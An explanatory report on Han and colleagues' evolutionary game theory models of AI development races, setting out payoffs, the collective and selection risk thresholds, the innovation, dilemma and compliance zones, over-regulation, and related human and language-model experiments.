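# Over-regulation and the safety dilemma in a competitive AI race without binding commitments

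## The race model and its terms

The safety dilemma and over-regulation are opposite ways a race between developers of artificial intelligence can go wrong. In a safety dilemma, developers cut corners to get ahead of one another, although they would all be better off if everyone were careful. In over-regulation, penalties make every developer careful even though the danger is low enough that faster, riskier work would have left them better off. Both ideas come from a series of papers that the computer scientist The Anh Han and his co-authors have published since 2019. The papers use evolutionary game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how behaviour spreads when people copy whoever does well.

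Two worries motivate the papers. Racers may overlook safety in order to win, and rules against this may stifle innovation that would have done people good. *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough*, an article in The Conversation by some of the same researchers, says there are hundreds of AI races, between companies and between countries, for marketing software as well as for military hardware. It is hard to tell which worry applies to a given race. Data on AI races are scarce, so Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, built a model instead.

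That 2020 journal paper sets out the race model on which the later papers build. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, let developers punish or reward one another and found that punishment can go too far. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, then added voluntary promises with penalties for breaking them, and compared the two failures. Because all three papers have the same first author, this report calls them the race paper, the incentives paper and the commitment paper.

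### Two developers, many rounds and one prize

Two developers compete to be the first to dominate some market with AI. In each round of the race, each developer either follows the safety precautions (SAFE) or skips them (UNSAFE). *Evolutionary game theory* (2023) describes UNSAFE as skipping some tests just to go faster. A SAFE round costs the developer an amount *c*, while an UNSAFE round costs nothing. Precautions also take time, so a SAFE developer moves at speed 1 and an UNSAFE one at speed *s*, where *s* > 1 is the speed advantage of skipping the precautions.

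In each round, the developers earn an income *b* from products they already have on the market and split it in proportion to their speeds. The first developer to finish the race also wins a large prize *B*. If they finish together, they share the prize.

The length of the race is uncertain because after each round there is a fixed probability that another follows. A developer who plays SAFE takes an average of *W* rounds (a 99% chance of continuing gives an average of 100), and an UNSAFE developer finishes in *W*/*s* rounds. A round has no set length in months or years, and Han and colleagues say in the incentives paper that they assume nothing about how long a race takes. A race is short if *B*/*W*, the prize spread over the rounds, is far larger than *b*, the income from a single round, and long otherwise. Even a thirty-year race would be short if the prize far exceeded everything the developers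 earned on the way. The commitment paper deals only with short races, and the numbers below describe one.

A developer who plays UNSAFE in every round faces a risk *p_r*, called the disaster probability, of a setback that wipes out all its gains, both its income from the rounds and the prize. The risk is proportional to the share of rounds in which the developer skips the precautions, so skipping them half the time carries a risk of *p_r*/2. In the basic version, the setback affects only the developer who took the risk, and the model leaves out harm to the rival or the public.

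### The payoffs

The papers mostly use one set of values: *b* = 4, *c* = 1, *s* = 1.5, *W* = 100 and *B* = 10,000. These are illustrative, not estimates for a real market. Leaving aside the prize and the disaster, a developer's payoffs from a single round with these values are as follows.

| Own choice | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | −*c* + *b*/2 = 1 | −*c* + *b*/(*s* + 1) = 0.6 |
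| UNSAFE | *sb*/(*s* + 1) = 2.4 | *b*/2 = 2 |

Two SAFE developers split the income of 4 and each pay 1 for precautions, while two UNSAFE developers split it and pay nothing. When a SAFE developer races an UNSAFE one, the UNSAFE developer is 1.5 times as fast and takes 2.4 of the 4. The SAFE developer gets the remaining 1.6 and still pays for its precautions.

In a single round, UNSAFE gives a developer a higher payoff than SAFE whatever its rival does. The selfish choice in the prisoner's dilemma has the same advantage, but there both players do worse when both are selfish than when both show restraint. Here two UNSAFE developers get 2 each and two SAFE developers get 1 each, so the only reason to choose SAFE is the probability of a disaster.

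The prize is on a different scale from the income developers earn each round, so Han and his co-authors average each developer's total earnings over the rounds the race lasts.

If both developers always play SAFE, the race takes 100 rounds and each gets half the prize, 5,000, or 50 a round. Adding the round income of 1 gives a payoff of 51. If both always play UNSAFE, each still gets 5,000, but in 100/1.5, or about 67, rounds, which is 75 a round. With a round income of 2, the payoff is 77 times 1 − *p_r*, the chance that no disaster occurs. If one plays UNSAFE against a SAFE rival, it always wins the whole 10,000 in about 67 rounds, or 150 a round. With a round income of 2.4, its payoff is 152.4 times 1 − *p_r*. The SAFE rival gets only its round income of 0.6.

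| Own strategy | Rival always SAFE | Rival always UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Always SAFE | *B*/(2*W*) + 1 = 51 | 0.6 |
| Always UNSAFE | (1 − *p_r*)(*sB*/*W* + 2.4) = 152.4(1 − *p_r*) | (1 − *p_r*)(*sB*/(2*W*) + 2) = 77(1 − *p_r*) |

The direct cost of safety has little effect on these four numbers. Removing it would only raise the 51 to 52. A careful developer mainly gives up speed, which leaves it no chance of winning the prize against a rival who is not careful.

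The gap between 51 and 77 also comes almost entirely from speed. Over a whole race, two SAFE developers make 5,100 each and two UNSAFE ones make about 5,133 each (before any disaster), but the UNSAFE pair finish in two thirds of the rounds. So any case for risky development in the model depends on the value of finishing sooner. That seems reasonable if a developer who finishes early can go on to the next race, or if the product benefits people from the day it arrives. Someone who cared only about the total from this one race would have little reason to prefer it.

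The third feature is that, in the top right-hand corner, the SAFE developer gets 0.6 against an UNSAFE rival whether or not the rival meets with disaster. If disaster does strike, the prize is lost, and the SAFE developer cannot carry on and win it. This makes caution look worse against a reckless rival than it would if second place were worth something, and the omission matters more as the probability of disaster rises.

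The race paper also includes a chance in each round that an UNSAFE developer is caught and earns nothing in that round. The two later papers drop this term for short races, where it makes little difference. With a detection chance of one half, the value behind the race paper's main results for short races, the four numbers become 51, 1.8, 151.2(1 − *p_r*) and 76.5(1 − *p_r*). Losing the income of some rounds does little to deter a developer who is after the prize.

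### How behaviour spreads

Predicting what developers will do requires an assumption about how they choose, as well as a payoff table. Han and his co-authors assume that developers observe one another and copy what seems to be working. This is a more modest assumption than that of classical game theory, in which each developer reasons out the best reply to the other.

The model has a population of 100 developers who meet in pairs to race. Each developer plays either always SAFE or always UNSAFE, and its payoff is its average over the rivals it might meet. From time to time, one developer compares itself with another, picked at random, and copies the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β*d*)), where *d* is how much higher the other's payoff is and β is the strength of copying. If β is zero, this probability is always 1/2. If β is large, the developer nearly always copies a developer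 with a higher payoff and almost never one with a lower payoff.

Suppose the disaster probability is 0.6 and a single UNSAFE developer appears among 99 SAFE ones. It earns 152.4 × 0.4, or about 61, while the SAFE ones average about 50.5 because they nearly always meet each other. A SAFE developer that compares itself with the newcomer has a 53% chance of copying it if β is 0.01, 74% if β is 0.1, and close to 100% if β is 1. The papers use all three values. Because copying is partly random, a strategy that earns more can still die out by chance, particularly while only one or two developers use it.

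If developers only copied each other, they would all eventually have the same strategy, and nothing would change after that. So the model also has a developer occasionally try a strategy at random. These experiments are so rare that each one either dies out or takes over the whole population before the next one comes. The population therefore spends nearly all its time either all SAFE or all UNSAFE, and the model calculates the share of time it spends in each state. When one of the papers gives a frequency of UNSAFE of 90%, it means that the whole population is UNSAFE 90% of the time, not that 90% of developers are UNSAFE at any given moment.

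There is a short cut for finding out which state wins. Write π(A, B) for what strategy A earns against strategy B. A is risk-dominant over B when

π(A, A) + π(A, B) > π(B, A) + π(B, B).

Halve both sides and the condition is that A earns more than B against an even mix of the two. It may seem odd that the even mix should decide things, when a new strategy always starts with a single developer. But in order to take over, it has to pass through every mix from 1 in 100 to 99 in 100, and what counts is the sum of its advantages and disadvantages along the way. Its advantage changes by the same amount with each developer who switches, so the average over the whole path is the advantage at the halfway point. (With 100 developers this is very nearly exact, and it becomes exact as the population grows.)

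With the disaster probability still at 0.6, a SAFE developer facing an even mix earns (51 + 0.6)/2, or 25.8, while an UNSAFE one earns (61 + 30.8)/2, or 45.9, so UNSAFE is risk-dominant by a wide margin. Even at the weak copying strength of 0.01, the copying formula makes a lone UNSAFE developer several hundred million times as likely to take over a SAFE population as a lone SAFE developer is to take over an UNSAFE one. The time shares therefore tend to lie near zero or near 100%, except in a narrow band where the two strategies earn about the same against an even mix.

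Han and colleagues also tested a third strategy, which plays SAFE in the first round and then copies the rival's previous move. This kind of reciprocity sustains cooperation in many repeated games, but not in a short race. By the second round the UNSAFE rival is half a step ahead, and from then on the two move at the same speed, so the rival still takes the prize. The reciprocator averages about 2, instead of the 0.6 that an always-SAFE player gets, while the rival averages 152 before accounting for the risk. This is why the results are almost the same with and without the third strategy, and why two strategies are enough for most purposes.

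In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how far real people behave like this. Their 338 participants played a version of the race in pairs, with the same four round payoffs and the same speed advantage of 1.5. The race lasted nine rounds on average, the prize was 100, and the most risk a player could build up was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers' pre-registered prediction that a higher risk would make people more careful failed, as UNSAFE play was no different at 60% and at 90%. UNSAFE play was associated with the rival's last move. For a participant who had just played SAFE and was level in the race, the odds of choosing UNSAFE were nearly twice as high if the rival had just played UNSAFE. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead.

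These last findings are exploratory, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading them as cause and effect. Still, they suggest that people adjust during a race, which conflicts with the assumption that developers pick one strategy and keep to it throughout. The copying process has somewhat better support. When Fernández Domingos and Han included players who open with SAFE or UNSAFE and then mirror their rival, the same kind of imitation model reproduced the pattern across the three risk levels, with weak copying and a good deal of random experimentation. This is a fairly weak test, though, because they had two settings to adjust and three groups to match.

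### Whose gain counts, and what "no commitment" means

Two expressions in these papers mean something narrower than they seem to.

The first term is "collectively preferred", which the papers apply to safe development when a population in which everyone plays SAFE has a higher average payoff than one in which everyone plays UNSAFE. In the example, the average payoff is 51 if everyone plays SAFE and 77(1 − *p_r*) if everyone plays UNSAFE. At a disaster probability of 0.6, the UNSAFE payoff is 30.8, so safety is collectively preferred, even though copying drives the developers toward UNSAFE, as the even mix showed. At 0.2, the UNSAFE payoff is 61.6, so the developers would on average be better off if all of them skipped the precautions.

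The papers refer to "social welfare" and society's interest, but they count only the developers' payoffs and leave out customers, employees and bystanders. Averaging also hides how losses are spread. At a risk of 0.2, one in five developers who play UNSAFE loses everything, and the calculation treats this as no worse than a certain loss of a fifth. Over-regulation in this model therefore means that the rules reduce the developers' combined payoff, and such rules could still be a good idea.

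The other expression is "without a commitment". In the commitment paper a commitment is a voluntary agreement between the two developers to play SAFE, with a sanction for anyone who signs it and then plays UNSAFE; a developer who never signs is free to take risks. One would naturally suppose that the comparison case, in which no commitments exist, is a free-for-all. It is not. Han and colleagues explain that they read the absence of commitment as a system in which commitment is not voluntary. Everyone counts as having agreed to play SAFE, without having had a choice, and anyone who plays UNSAFE faces the sanction. (The explanation is missing from the preprint by Han and colleagues, which makes the same comparison, so readers who know only that version could easily take it the wrong way.)

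The sanction slows a developer down instead of fining it, which makes sense in a race where speed matters more than almost anything else. Either the other developer imposes it, giving up some of its own speed to do so, or an outside institution such as the European Union does. In the incentives paper, Han and colleagues suggest that a developer might sanction a company that ignores the rules by reporting its misconduct to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to share and collaborate with it.

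With no rules, developers face the payoffs in the table above, without any penalty. With an unconditional sanction, which is what the commitment paper means by having no commitment, the penalty applies to every UNSAFE developer, regardless of the level of risk or any promise it made. With a binding commitment, the penalty applies only to developers who made the commitment and broke it.

The distinction matters most for over-regulation. In a short race with no rules, a developer who skips precautions while its rival takes them wins the entire prize. This gives developers a stronger incentive to choose UNSAFE than their collective interest does, so they take precautions only when the danger is so great that doing so is also in their collective interest. In this model they may well take too many risks, but they can take too few only if they face penalties.

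## Working out which outcome is wanted and which one competition produces

Diagnosing a race takes two comparisons. The first determines whether developers earn more when everyone plays SAFE or when everyone plays UNSAFE, and it requires only the payoffs developers get against a rival who makes the same choice. The second determines which behaviour spreads when developers copy one another, and it requires all four payoffs in the table. In these papers, a race has gone wrong when the behaviour that prevails is not the one with the highest collective payoff.

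### When careful development pays better for everyone

Take the payoffs of two SAFE developers and of two UNSAFE ones from the earlier table, with the round incomes written in symbols. All-SAFE pays more when

*B*/(2*W*) + *b*/2 − *c* > (1 − *p_r*)(*sB*/(2*W*) + *b*/2).

In a short race the prize terms are so much larger than *b* and *c* that the smaller terms can be dropped. *B*/(2*W*) then cancels from both sides, which leaves 1 > *s*(1 − *p_r*), or

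*p_r* > 1 − 1/*s*.

Safe development is wanted when the chance of losing everything, *p_r*, is greater than the share of time a pair saves by skipping the precautions. That share is the collective threshold. An UNSAFE pair needs only 1/*s* of the time a SAFE pair needs, so the threshold is 1 − 1/*s*, or about 0.33 when *s* = 1.5. The full payoffs give nearly the same answer, since 51 > 77(1 − *p_r*) when *p_r* is above 0.338.

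Neither the prize nor the cost of precautions remains in the formula. Doubling the prize doubles both the gain from speed and the loss from a disaster, so a bigger prize does not by itself make risky work more or less desirable for developers as a group.

The threshold is much lower if moving faster does not end the race sooner. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, the number of rounds did not depend on the players' speed. Over nine rounds, players in a SAFE pair would make 59 each on average, and players in an UNSAFE pair would make 68 each before any setback. With the same speed advantage of 1.5, the collective threshold is therefore about 0.13 instead of 0.33.

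### Which behaviour spreads

Payoffs are easier to compare in units of *B*/(2*W*) (50 in the example), which is half the prize spread over a SAFE developer's rounds. With the small terms dropped again, the payoffs in a short race are as follows.

| Own strategy | Rival always SAFE | Rival always UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Always SAFE | 1 | 0 |
| Always UNSAFE | 2*s*(1 − *p_r*) | *s*(1 − *p_r*) |

The risk-dominance test adds up each row. SAFE earns more against an even mix of the two when 1 > 3*s*(1 − *p_r*), or

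*p_r* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

The selection threshold is *p_r* = 1 − 1/(3*s*). The factor of 3 arises because an UNSAFE developer wins the whole prize against a SAFE rival and half of it against an UNSAFE one, a total of three halves, while a SAFE developer wins half against a SAFE rival and nothing against an UNSAFE one. With *s* = 1.5, the threshold is 1 − 1/4.5, or 0.78. Setting the full payoffs equal, 51.6 = 229.4(1 − *p_r*), gives 0.775.

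Suppose each developer got half the prize regardless of what its rival did. The rows would then add up to 2 and 2*s*(1 − *p_r*), and the selection threshold would fall to 1 − 1/*s*, the same as the collective one. The whole gap between the two thresholds therefore comes from the half of the prize that an UNSAFE developer takes from a SAFE rival. That half is a gain for the UNSAFE developer but only a transfer between the two. Han and colleagues give the same reason in the incentives paper: developers who ignore safety can always win the prize from those who do not.

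For risks up to about 0.67, UNSAFE earns more than SAFE whatever the rival does, so a developer's best reply is enough to predict which behaviour competition produces. Above that, it is not enough, because the best reply is to do the same as the rival and either behaviour can persist once everyone has adopted it. At a risk of 0.7, for example, a lone UNSAFE developer among SAFE ones averages 45.7, while the others get about 50.5. A lone SAFE developer among UNSAFE ones gets only 0.6, while the others get about 23.

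UNSAFE still wins in the long run at this risk because it can get started much more easily. It does better than SAFE once about a fifth of developers use it, whereas SAFE needs about four fifths to do better than UNSAFE. Chance copying carries the population past the lower threshold far more often than past the higher one, which is what the even mix measures. A careful industry at a risk of 0.7 could last for some time, but UNSAFE is more common in the model's long-run average.

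Developers' behaviour changes sharply at the selection threshold. With a copying strength of 0.01, the population is UNSAFE about 96% of the time at a risk of 0.75 and about 8% of the time at 0.80. Behaviour barely changes at the collective threshold. Developers play UNSAFE nearly all the time at risks of both 0.3 and 0.4, even though at 0.4 they would all be better off if they stopped, so an observer could not tell from their behaviour alone that the race had crossed this threshold.

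The collective threshold can be calculated from the payoffs, but the selection threshold is a prediction about behaviour, and the evidence from people is not encouraging. The even-mix test puts the selection threshold at a risk of about 0.66 in Fernández Domingos and Han's version of the game. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play that game in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Their theoretical benchmark comes from the same experiment's evolutionary model, which also includes players who copy their rival's last move. In that benchmark, the most common strategy at a risk of 0.1 is always UNSAFE. At 0.6 it is to open with UNSAFE and then copy, which leads to UNSAFE in every round when both players do it, and at 0.9 it is to open with SAFE and then copy. Under both versions of the theory, developers switch to SAFE somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9, but the experiment's participants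 showed no detectable change over that range. The selection threshold is therefore better read as showing the direction in which competition pushes than as a forecast of what a given group of developers will do.

### The three zones

Because 1/(3*s*) is smaller than 1/*s*, the selection threshold is always higher than the collective threshold. The two thresholds divide the possible risks into three zones, which Han and colleagues name in the race paper. The figures below are for *s* = 1.5.

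In the innovation zone, where the risk is below 0.33, developers play UNSAFE and are better off for it. The earlier example, with a risk of 0.2, falls in this zone.

In the dilemma zone, where the risk is between 0.33 and 0.78, developers still play UNSAFE, although they would all get a higher payoff if everyone played SAFE. The example with a risk of 0.6 falls in this zone. The loss is negligible at the bottom of the zone and grows toward the top. Just below the selection threshold, developers get about a third of the payoff they would get if everyone played SAFE, and in a short race this holds for any speed advantage.

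In the compliance zone, where the risk is above 0.78, the danger is high enough that developers are careful without being forced. At a risk of 0.9, their payoff is 51, and it would fall to 7.7 if they all stopped being careful.

Han and colleagues conclude that in a short race only the dilemma zone needs rules against unsafe work. Such rules would change nothing in the compliance zone and could do harm in the innovation zone. They allow that encouraging the behaviour that already prevails might help in those two zones if developers are still experimenting and have been slow to copy whoever does best.

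The zones move with the speed advantage, as the short-race formulas show.

| Speed advantage | Innovation zone | Dilemma zone | Compliance zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | below 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.68 | above 0.68 |
| 1.5 | below 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.78 | above 0.78 |
| 3 | below 0.67 | 0.67 to 0.89 | above 0.89 |

Raising *s* from 1.5 to 3 halves the width of the dilemma zone, which is 2/(3*s*), and moves the zone upward. A race with a risk of 0.8 moves from the compliance zone into the dilemma zone, because the greater speed makes it worth gambling against rivals. A race with a risk of 0.6 moves from the dilemma zone into the innovation zone. In the model, developers then do better on average if they all accept a 60% chance of ruin to triple their speed, because 40% of three times the income is more than the original income. This would be odd advice to give a regulator, and it depends heavily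 on averaging over developers and leaving out everyone else's losses.

I think the top row would matter more for policy if real precautions turned out to take little time. When skipping them makes a developer only 5% faster, developers collectively gain almost nothing from doing so, and safe development is the wanted outcome at any risk above about 5%. Competition still favours UNSAFE up to a risk of 68%, because being slightly faster is enough to win the entire prize. Making precautions quicker therefore doesn't remove the dilemma in this model unless it eliminates the speed advantage entirely.

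With more than two developers, the collective threshold stays where it is and the selection threshold rises.

### The two failures in one table

The collective threshold determines which outcome is wanted. Developers' behaviour depends on competition and on any sanctions or agreements in force. Combining the two gives four cases.

| | SAFE is common | UNSAFE is common |
|---|---|---|
| **SAFE is wanted** (risk above the collective threshold) | No failure, as in the compliance zone | Safety dilemma |
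| **UNSAFE is wanted** (risk below the collective threshold) | Over-regulation | No failure, as in the innovation zone |

Han and colleagues define the two failures in these terms in the commitment paper. None of the three zones falls in the over-regulation cell, because the zones describe a race without sanctions.

Despite its name, UNSAFE development counts as a failure only in the top row. If developers skip precautions at a risk of 0.2 with a speed advantage of 1.5, that is the wanted outcome in the model, and a regulator who stopped them would reduce their income by about a sixth. Finding that developers cut corners is therefore not enough to show a safety dilemma. Full compliance is also not enough to show that the rules are working well, since developers would all follow the rules in the over-regulation cell too.

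A sanction can change which outcome competition produces, but not which outcome is wanted, because that depends on how dangerous the technology is and how much time the precautions take. Whether a sanction corrects a failure or creates one therefore depends on which outcome was wanted in that race.

### What one would need to know about a real race

Placing a real race in the table requires estimates of the disaster probability and the speed advantage, and some idea of whether the race is short.

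The row depends on whether *s*(1 − *p_r*) is above or below 1, so the speed advantage *s* and the risk *p_r* have to be estimated together. At a risk of 10%, a race is in the bottom row if skipping precautions saves more than a tenth of the development time, and in the top row if it saves less. With a speed advantage of 1.5, knowing only that the risk is between 0.2 and 0.5 is not enough to decide whether to encourage safety or leave developers alone. The column is easier to determine, at least in principle, because one can observe what developers do.

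The third matters because both formulas assume that the prize is much larger than all other income. They stay fairly accurate when the prize is less dominant. If the prize of 10,000 were spread over 1,000 rounds instead of 100, it would be worth 10 a round against a round income of 4, and the thresholds would still be 0.37 and 0.75. In a very long race the formulas no longer apply, and the collective threshold no longer depends on the speed advantage.

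In public, the researchers have stressed race length most. The Next Web's *We used game theory to determine which AI projects should be regulated* (2022), a reprint of their article in The Conversation, divides races into "AI sprints" and "AI marathons" and says it would make sense to regulate the sprints. It says regulators should work out how long different races are likely to last and apply different rules accordingly. The race paper's findings are more complicated, because sprints in the innovation and compliance zones need no rules. A regulator would therefore need to know more than that a race was short to decide whether to regulate it.

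The risk is probably the hardest of the three to find out in time. In the commitment paper, Han and colleagues say that people may not learn how risky a technology is until it has been audited, or even widely adopted, and that by then it may be too late for useful rules. They connect this with a problem David Collingridge raised in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), that the effects of a technology are hard to predict before it is in use and hard to control afterwards. The speed advantage is not easy to know beforehand either, because measuring it means comparing how long a project took with how long it would have taken with different precautions, and only the first can be observed.

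## When competition leaves safety wanted but rare

At a disaster probability of 0.6, two developers who always play SAFE earn 51 each per round. If one of them starts skipping precautions, its payoff rises to about 61. It has a 60% chance of losing everything, but it wins the whole prize instead of half and wins it sooner. The other developer's payoff drops from 51 to 0.6. That developer can recover to about 31 by skipping precautions too, which also lowers the first developer's payoff to about 31. Each developer raises its own payoff when it switches, but both end up about 40% worse off than when they started. In the commitment paper, Han and colleagues describe safety in this situation as "desired but infrequent".

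The first developer to cut corners does nearly all the damage. Two careful developers earn 102 between them. That total falls to about 62 when one of them switches, and stays at about 62 when the other follows. The first switch already sets the race at the faster speed, with a 60% risk to the prize, so the second only moves half of what is left from one developer to the other. For the same reason, unilateral restraint barely raises the total. A developer who goes back to SAFE while its rival carries on loses about 30 a round, and nearly all of it goes to the rival.

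In a large population, developers switch one at a time.

| Share playing UNSAFE | Payoff of an UNSAFE developer | Payoff of a SAFE developer | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61 (for the first to switch) | 51 | 51 |
| One quarter | 53 | 38 | 42 |
| Half | 46 | 26 | 36 |
| Three quarters | 38 | 13 | 32 |
| All | 31 | 0.6 (for the first to switch back) | 31 |

In every row, a developer gains by switching to UNSAFE, and the gain grows from about 10 in the first row to about 30 in the last. Once a third of developers play UNSAFE, even those developers earn less than the 51 that everyone earned at the start. But they have no reason to switch back, because a SAFE developer in the same population earns only about 34.

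In this account, nobody underestimates the danger or enjoys taking risks. The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han gives some support to the second point. Before the race, participants chose among gambles, a standard measure of willingness to take risks. Contrary to what the researchers had predicted in advance, these choices did not significantly predict who would play UNSAFE.

### Two games in one zone

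The payoffs show that the dilemma zone contains two different games, although the papers treat it as a single region. The following split is this report's own calculation.

A single round of the race is not a prisoner's dilemma, as the round payoffs showed, but the whole race is one over part of the dilemma zone. Being UNSAFE against an UNSAFE rival always pays there, so the question is whether it also pays against a SAFE one. With payoffs in units of half the prize per round, as before, it does when 2*s*(1 − *p_r*) > 1, or

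*p_r* < 1 − 1/(2*s*).

With a speed advantage of 1.5, the race is a prisoner's dilemma for risks from 0.33 to 0.67.

From 0.67 to 0.78, where the best reply is to do the same as the rival, it is a coordination game. A developer would rather be careful as long as its rival is, but it can't be sure of that. Playing SAFE is worthwhile only if the chance that the rival is also SAFE is greater than

*s*(1 − *p_r*) / (1 − *s*(1 − *p_r*)).

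That comes to about 80% at a risk of 0.7 and 60% at 0.75. At the selection threshold of 0.78 it is exactly 50%, which is why the even mix gives the right test. At a risk of 0.6 the formula gives 150%, meaning a developer would want to cut corners even if certain its rival was careful.

The lower three quarters of the dilemma zone is a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the speed advantage. Assurances alone don't help there, so the payoffs have to change. At a risk of 0.6, a penalty would have to take more than 10 per round from a lone corner-cutter, about a sixth of its earnings. At 0.4, it would have to take more than 40, or 44%. The penalty also has to stay in place, because the temptation to cut corners returns as soon as it is removed.

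In the coordination game, developers need a reason to trust one another. Inspections with results visible to rivals might provide one, as might a joint announcement if developers believed it. A temporary intervention could be enough if it lasted until enough developers were careful for copying to favour SAFE. Fernández Domingos and Han list transparency, coordination, monitoring and credible commitments as ways to relieve the pressure to match an unsafe rival. By the calculation above, transparency alone could work only in the top quarter of the dilemma zone, because lower down developers could still want to cut corners even when they saw their rivals being careful.

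The two ranges differ in how long a SAFE population lasts, but the model's long-run averages don't show this because the population is UNSAFE nearly all the time in both. With a copying strength of 0.1, a single UNSAFE developer among 99 SAFE ones takes over the population about 65% of the time at a risk of 0.6, but only about once in 1,100 attempts at 0.7. A regulator who found an industry already SAFE at a risk of 0.7 would therefore have good reason to keep it that way.

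One limitation is that the model allows developers only two strategies, always skipping precautions or never skipping them, so a developer that wants to get ahead must take on the full risk. But the risk is proportional to the share of rounds in which a developer skips precautions, while any lead wins the prize. If a developer skipped them in just one round out of about a hundred, it would finish half a step ahead of a SAFE rival, at a risk of 0.7% instead of 70%, and earn about 100 a round instead of 51. All-SAFE is not stable against this strategy at any level of risk.

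Something similar happens in the experiment's version of the game. At a risk of 0.6, a player who always plays UNSAFE against an always-SAFE rival would earn about 49 over the race, while two always-SAFE players would earn 59 each, so with only those two strategies, the game is a coordination game. But when Fernández Domingos and Han include copying strategies, they find that the equilibrium strategies at that risk are to play UNSAFE throughout or to open with UNSAFE and then copy. Against an always-SAFE rival, a player who opens with UNSAFE and then copies skips the precautions once, faces a risk of about 8%, and can expect to earn about 100.

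The coordination game exists only if small lapses do not decide who wins. That may well be true in real markets, where a product that arrives a few days earlier rarely captures the whole market. But in the model, the upper quarter of the dilemma zone is less stable than it appears from the two-strategy payoffs.

### Why copying the rival's last move does not help

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, copying the other player's last move works because someone who cheats gains once and then loses the benefits of cooperation in every later round. If the game is likely to last long enough, those losses outweigh the gain.

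In a short race, a developer that plays UNSAFE has almost nothing to lose from retaliation in the later rounds. When a reciprocating developer responds to an UNSAFE rival by playing UNSAFE too, the rival's income falls from 2.4 to 2 a round. Its share of the prize, worth 150 a round before accounting for the risk, stays the same, so the rival loses 0.4 out of 152.4.

The reciprocator also cannot win the prize back, because matching its rival's speed never closes the half-step gap from the first round. To finish level, a developer would have to play UNSAFE from the start, which would leave no cooperation to sustain.

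With the full payoffs, replacing always-SAFE developers with reciprocators lowers the selection threshold from 0.775 to 0.769. In the incentives paper, Han and colleagues contrast this with the usual results on repeated dilemmas and conclude that something other than reciprocity has to drive the race toward safety. In the race paper, Han and colleagues found that reciprocity helps more in long races, where developers care mostly about the income of each round, because the threat that others will also turn unsafe confines UNSAFE play to lower risks.

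Reciprocity can also do harm, because a developer who copies its rival copies bad behaviour as readily as good. Han and colleagues raise the possibility that an accidental mistake in a team's safety process could set off lasting retaliation, but they leave it for future work. For example, if two developers each copy the other's previous move, one accidental UNSAFE round would lead them to take turns skipping the precautions for the rest of the race.

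In the human experiment, UNSAFE play was associated with the rival's last move. When Pham and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the participants' choices, that move was by far the best predictor, with 48% of the total weight across five factors. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that unsafe development may spread through defensive responses of this kind, as developers who dislike risk match a rival to avoid falling behind.

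Adding copying strategies to the theory does not make safe play common either. The evolutionary benchmark that Pham and colleagues use includes them and still predicts 98.0% UNSAFE play at a risk of 0.6, though only 1.9% at 0.9. These figures are for the experiment's shorter game and smaller prize, where round income counts for more than in the main example. If anything, those conditions should favor reciprocity.

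### More than two developers

The supporting material to the race paper extends the race to *N* developers. Whoever finishes first wins the prize, and developers who tie for first split it equally. So if any developer is UNSAFE, the UNSAFE ones share the prize and the SAFE ones win nothing.

The collective threshold does not change with the number of developers, *N*. Each developer gets an *N*th of the prize whether all of them are SAFE or all are UNSAFE, so *N* cancels out.

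To find the selection threshold, Han and colleagues extend the risk-dominance test by adding up what each strategy earns in every possible mix of the group. A SAFE developer wins a share of the prize in only one of these, when all the others are SAFE too, and that share is 1/*N*. An UNSAFE developer wins in all of them. It takes the whole prize if it is the only UNSAFE one, half if there are two, a third if there are three, and so on. These shares add up to

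*H_N* = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*.

An UNSAFE developer also collects its share *s* times as fast and keeps it with probability 1 − *p_r*. SAFE therefore wins the test when 1/*N* > *s*(1 − *p_r*)*H_N*, or

*p_r* > 1 − 1/(*N* · *H_N* · *s*).

For two developers, *N* · *H_N* is 2 × 1.5 = 3, which gives the earlier threshold of 1 − 1/(3*s*). For five developers, it is 5 × 2.283, or about 11.4, so with a speed advantage of 1.5, the dilemma zone runs from 0.33 to 0.94.

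The upper limit of the prisoner's dilemma also changes. A lone corner-cutter wins the whole prize instead of an *N*th of it, so cutting corners is the better choice against careful rivals for any risk below 1 − 1/(*N**s*). The table gives both limits for a speed advantage of *s* = 1.5.

| Developers | Prisoner's dilemma | Coordination game within the dilemma zone | Compliance zone |
|---|---|---|---|
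| 2 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.67 to 0.78 | above 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.33 to 0.78 | 0.78 to 0.88 | above 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.33 to 0.87 | 0.87 to 0.94 | above 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.33 to 0.93 | 0.93 to 0.98 | above 0.98 |

Adding competitors widens the dilemma zone and makes more of it a prisoner's dilemma, where mutual trust would not be enough. It also increases the losses. At a risk of 0.9, a two-developer race would be in the compliance zone. With five developers at the same risk, the model predicts that none will be careful and each will earn about 3 a round, compared with about 20 if all five were careful.

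Han and colleagues' explanation for the effect is that a larger group is more likely to contain at least one UNSAFE developer, who then wins the race. A SAFE developer can win only if every rival also plays SAFE. If each rival does so independently with a probability of 90%, the chance that all of them do is 90% with one rival, 66% with four and 39% with nine. Reciprocity does not change the threshold here either. In the group version, a reciprocator plays SAFE only if everyone did in the previous round, so one UNSAFE developer is enough to end cooperation for the whole group.

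This result depends heavily on the winner taking everything. If a careful developer could finish third and still stay in business, one reckless rival out of nine would matter much less. In the model, every developer in a group also races for the same prize, so *N* is the number of serious contenders for one market, not the number of companies in the industry.

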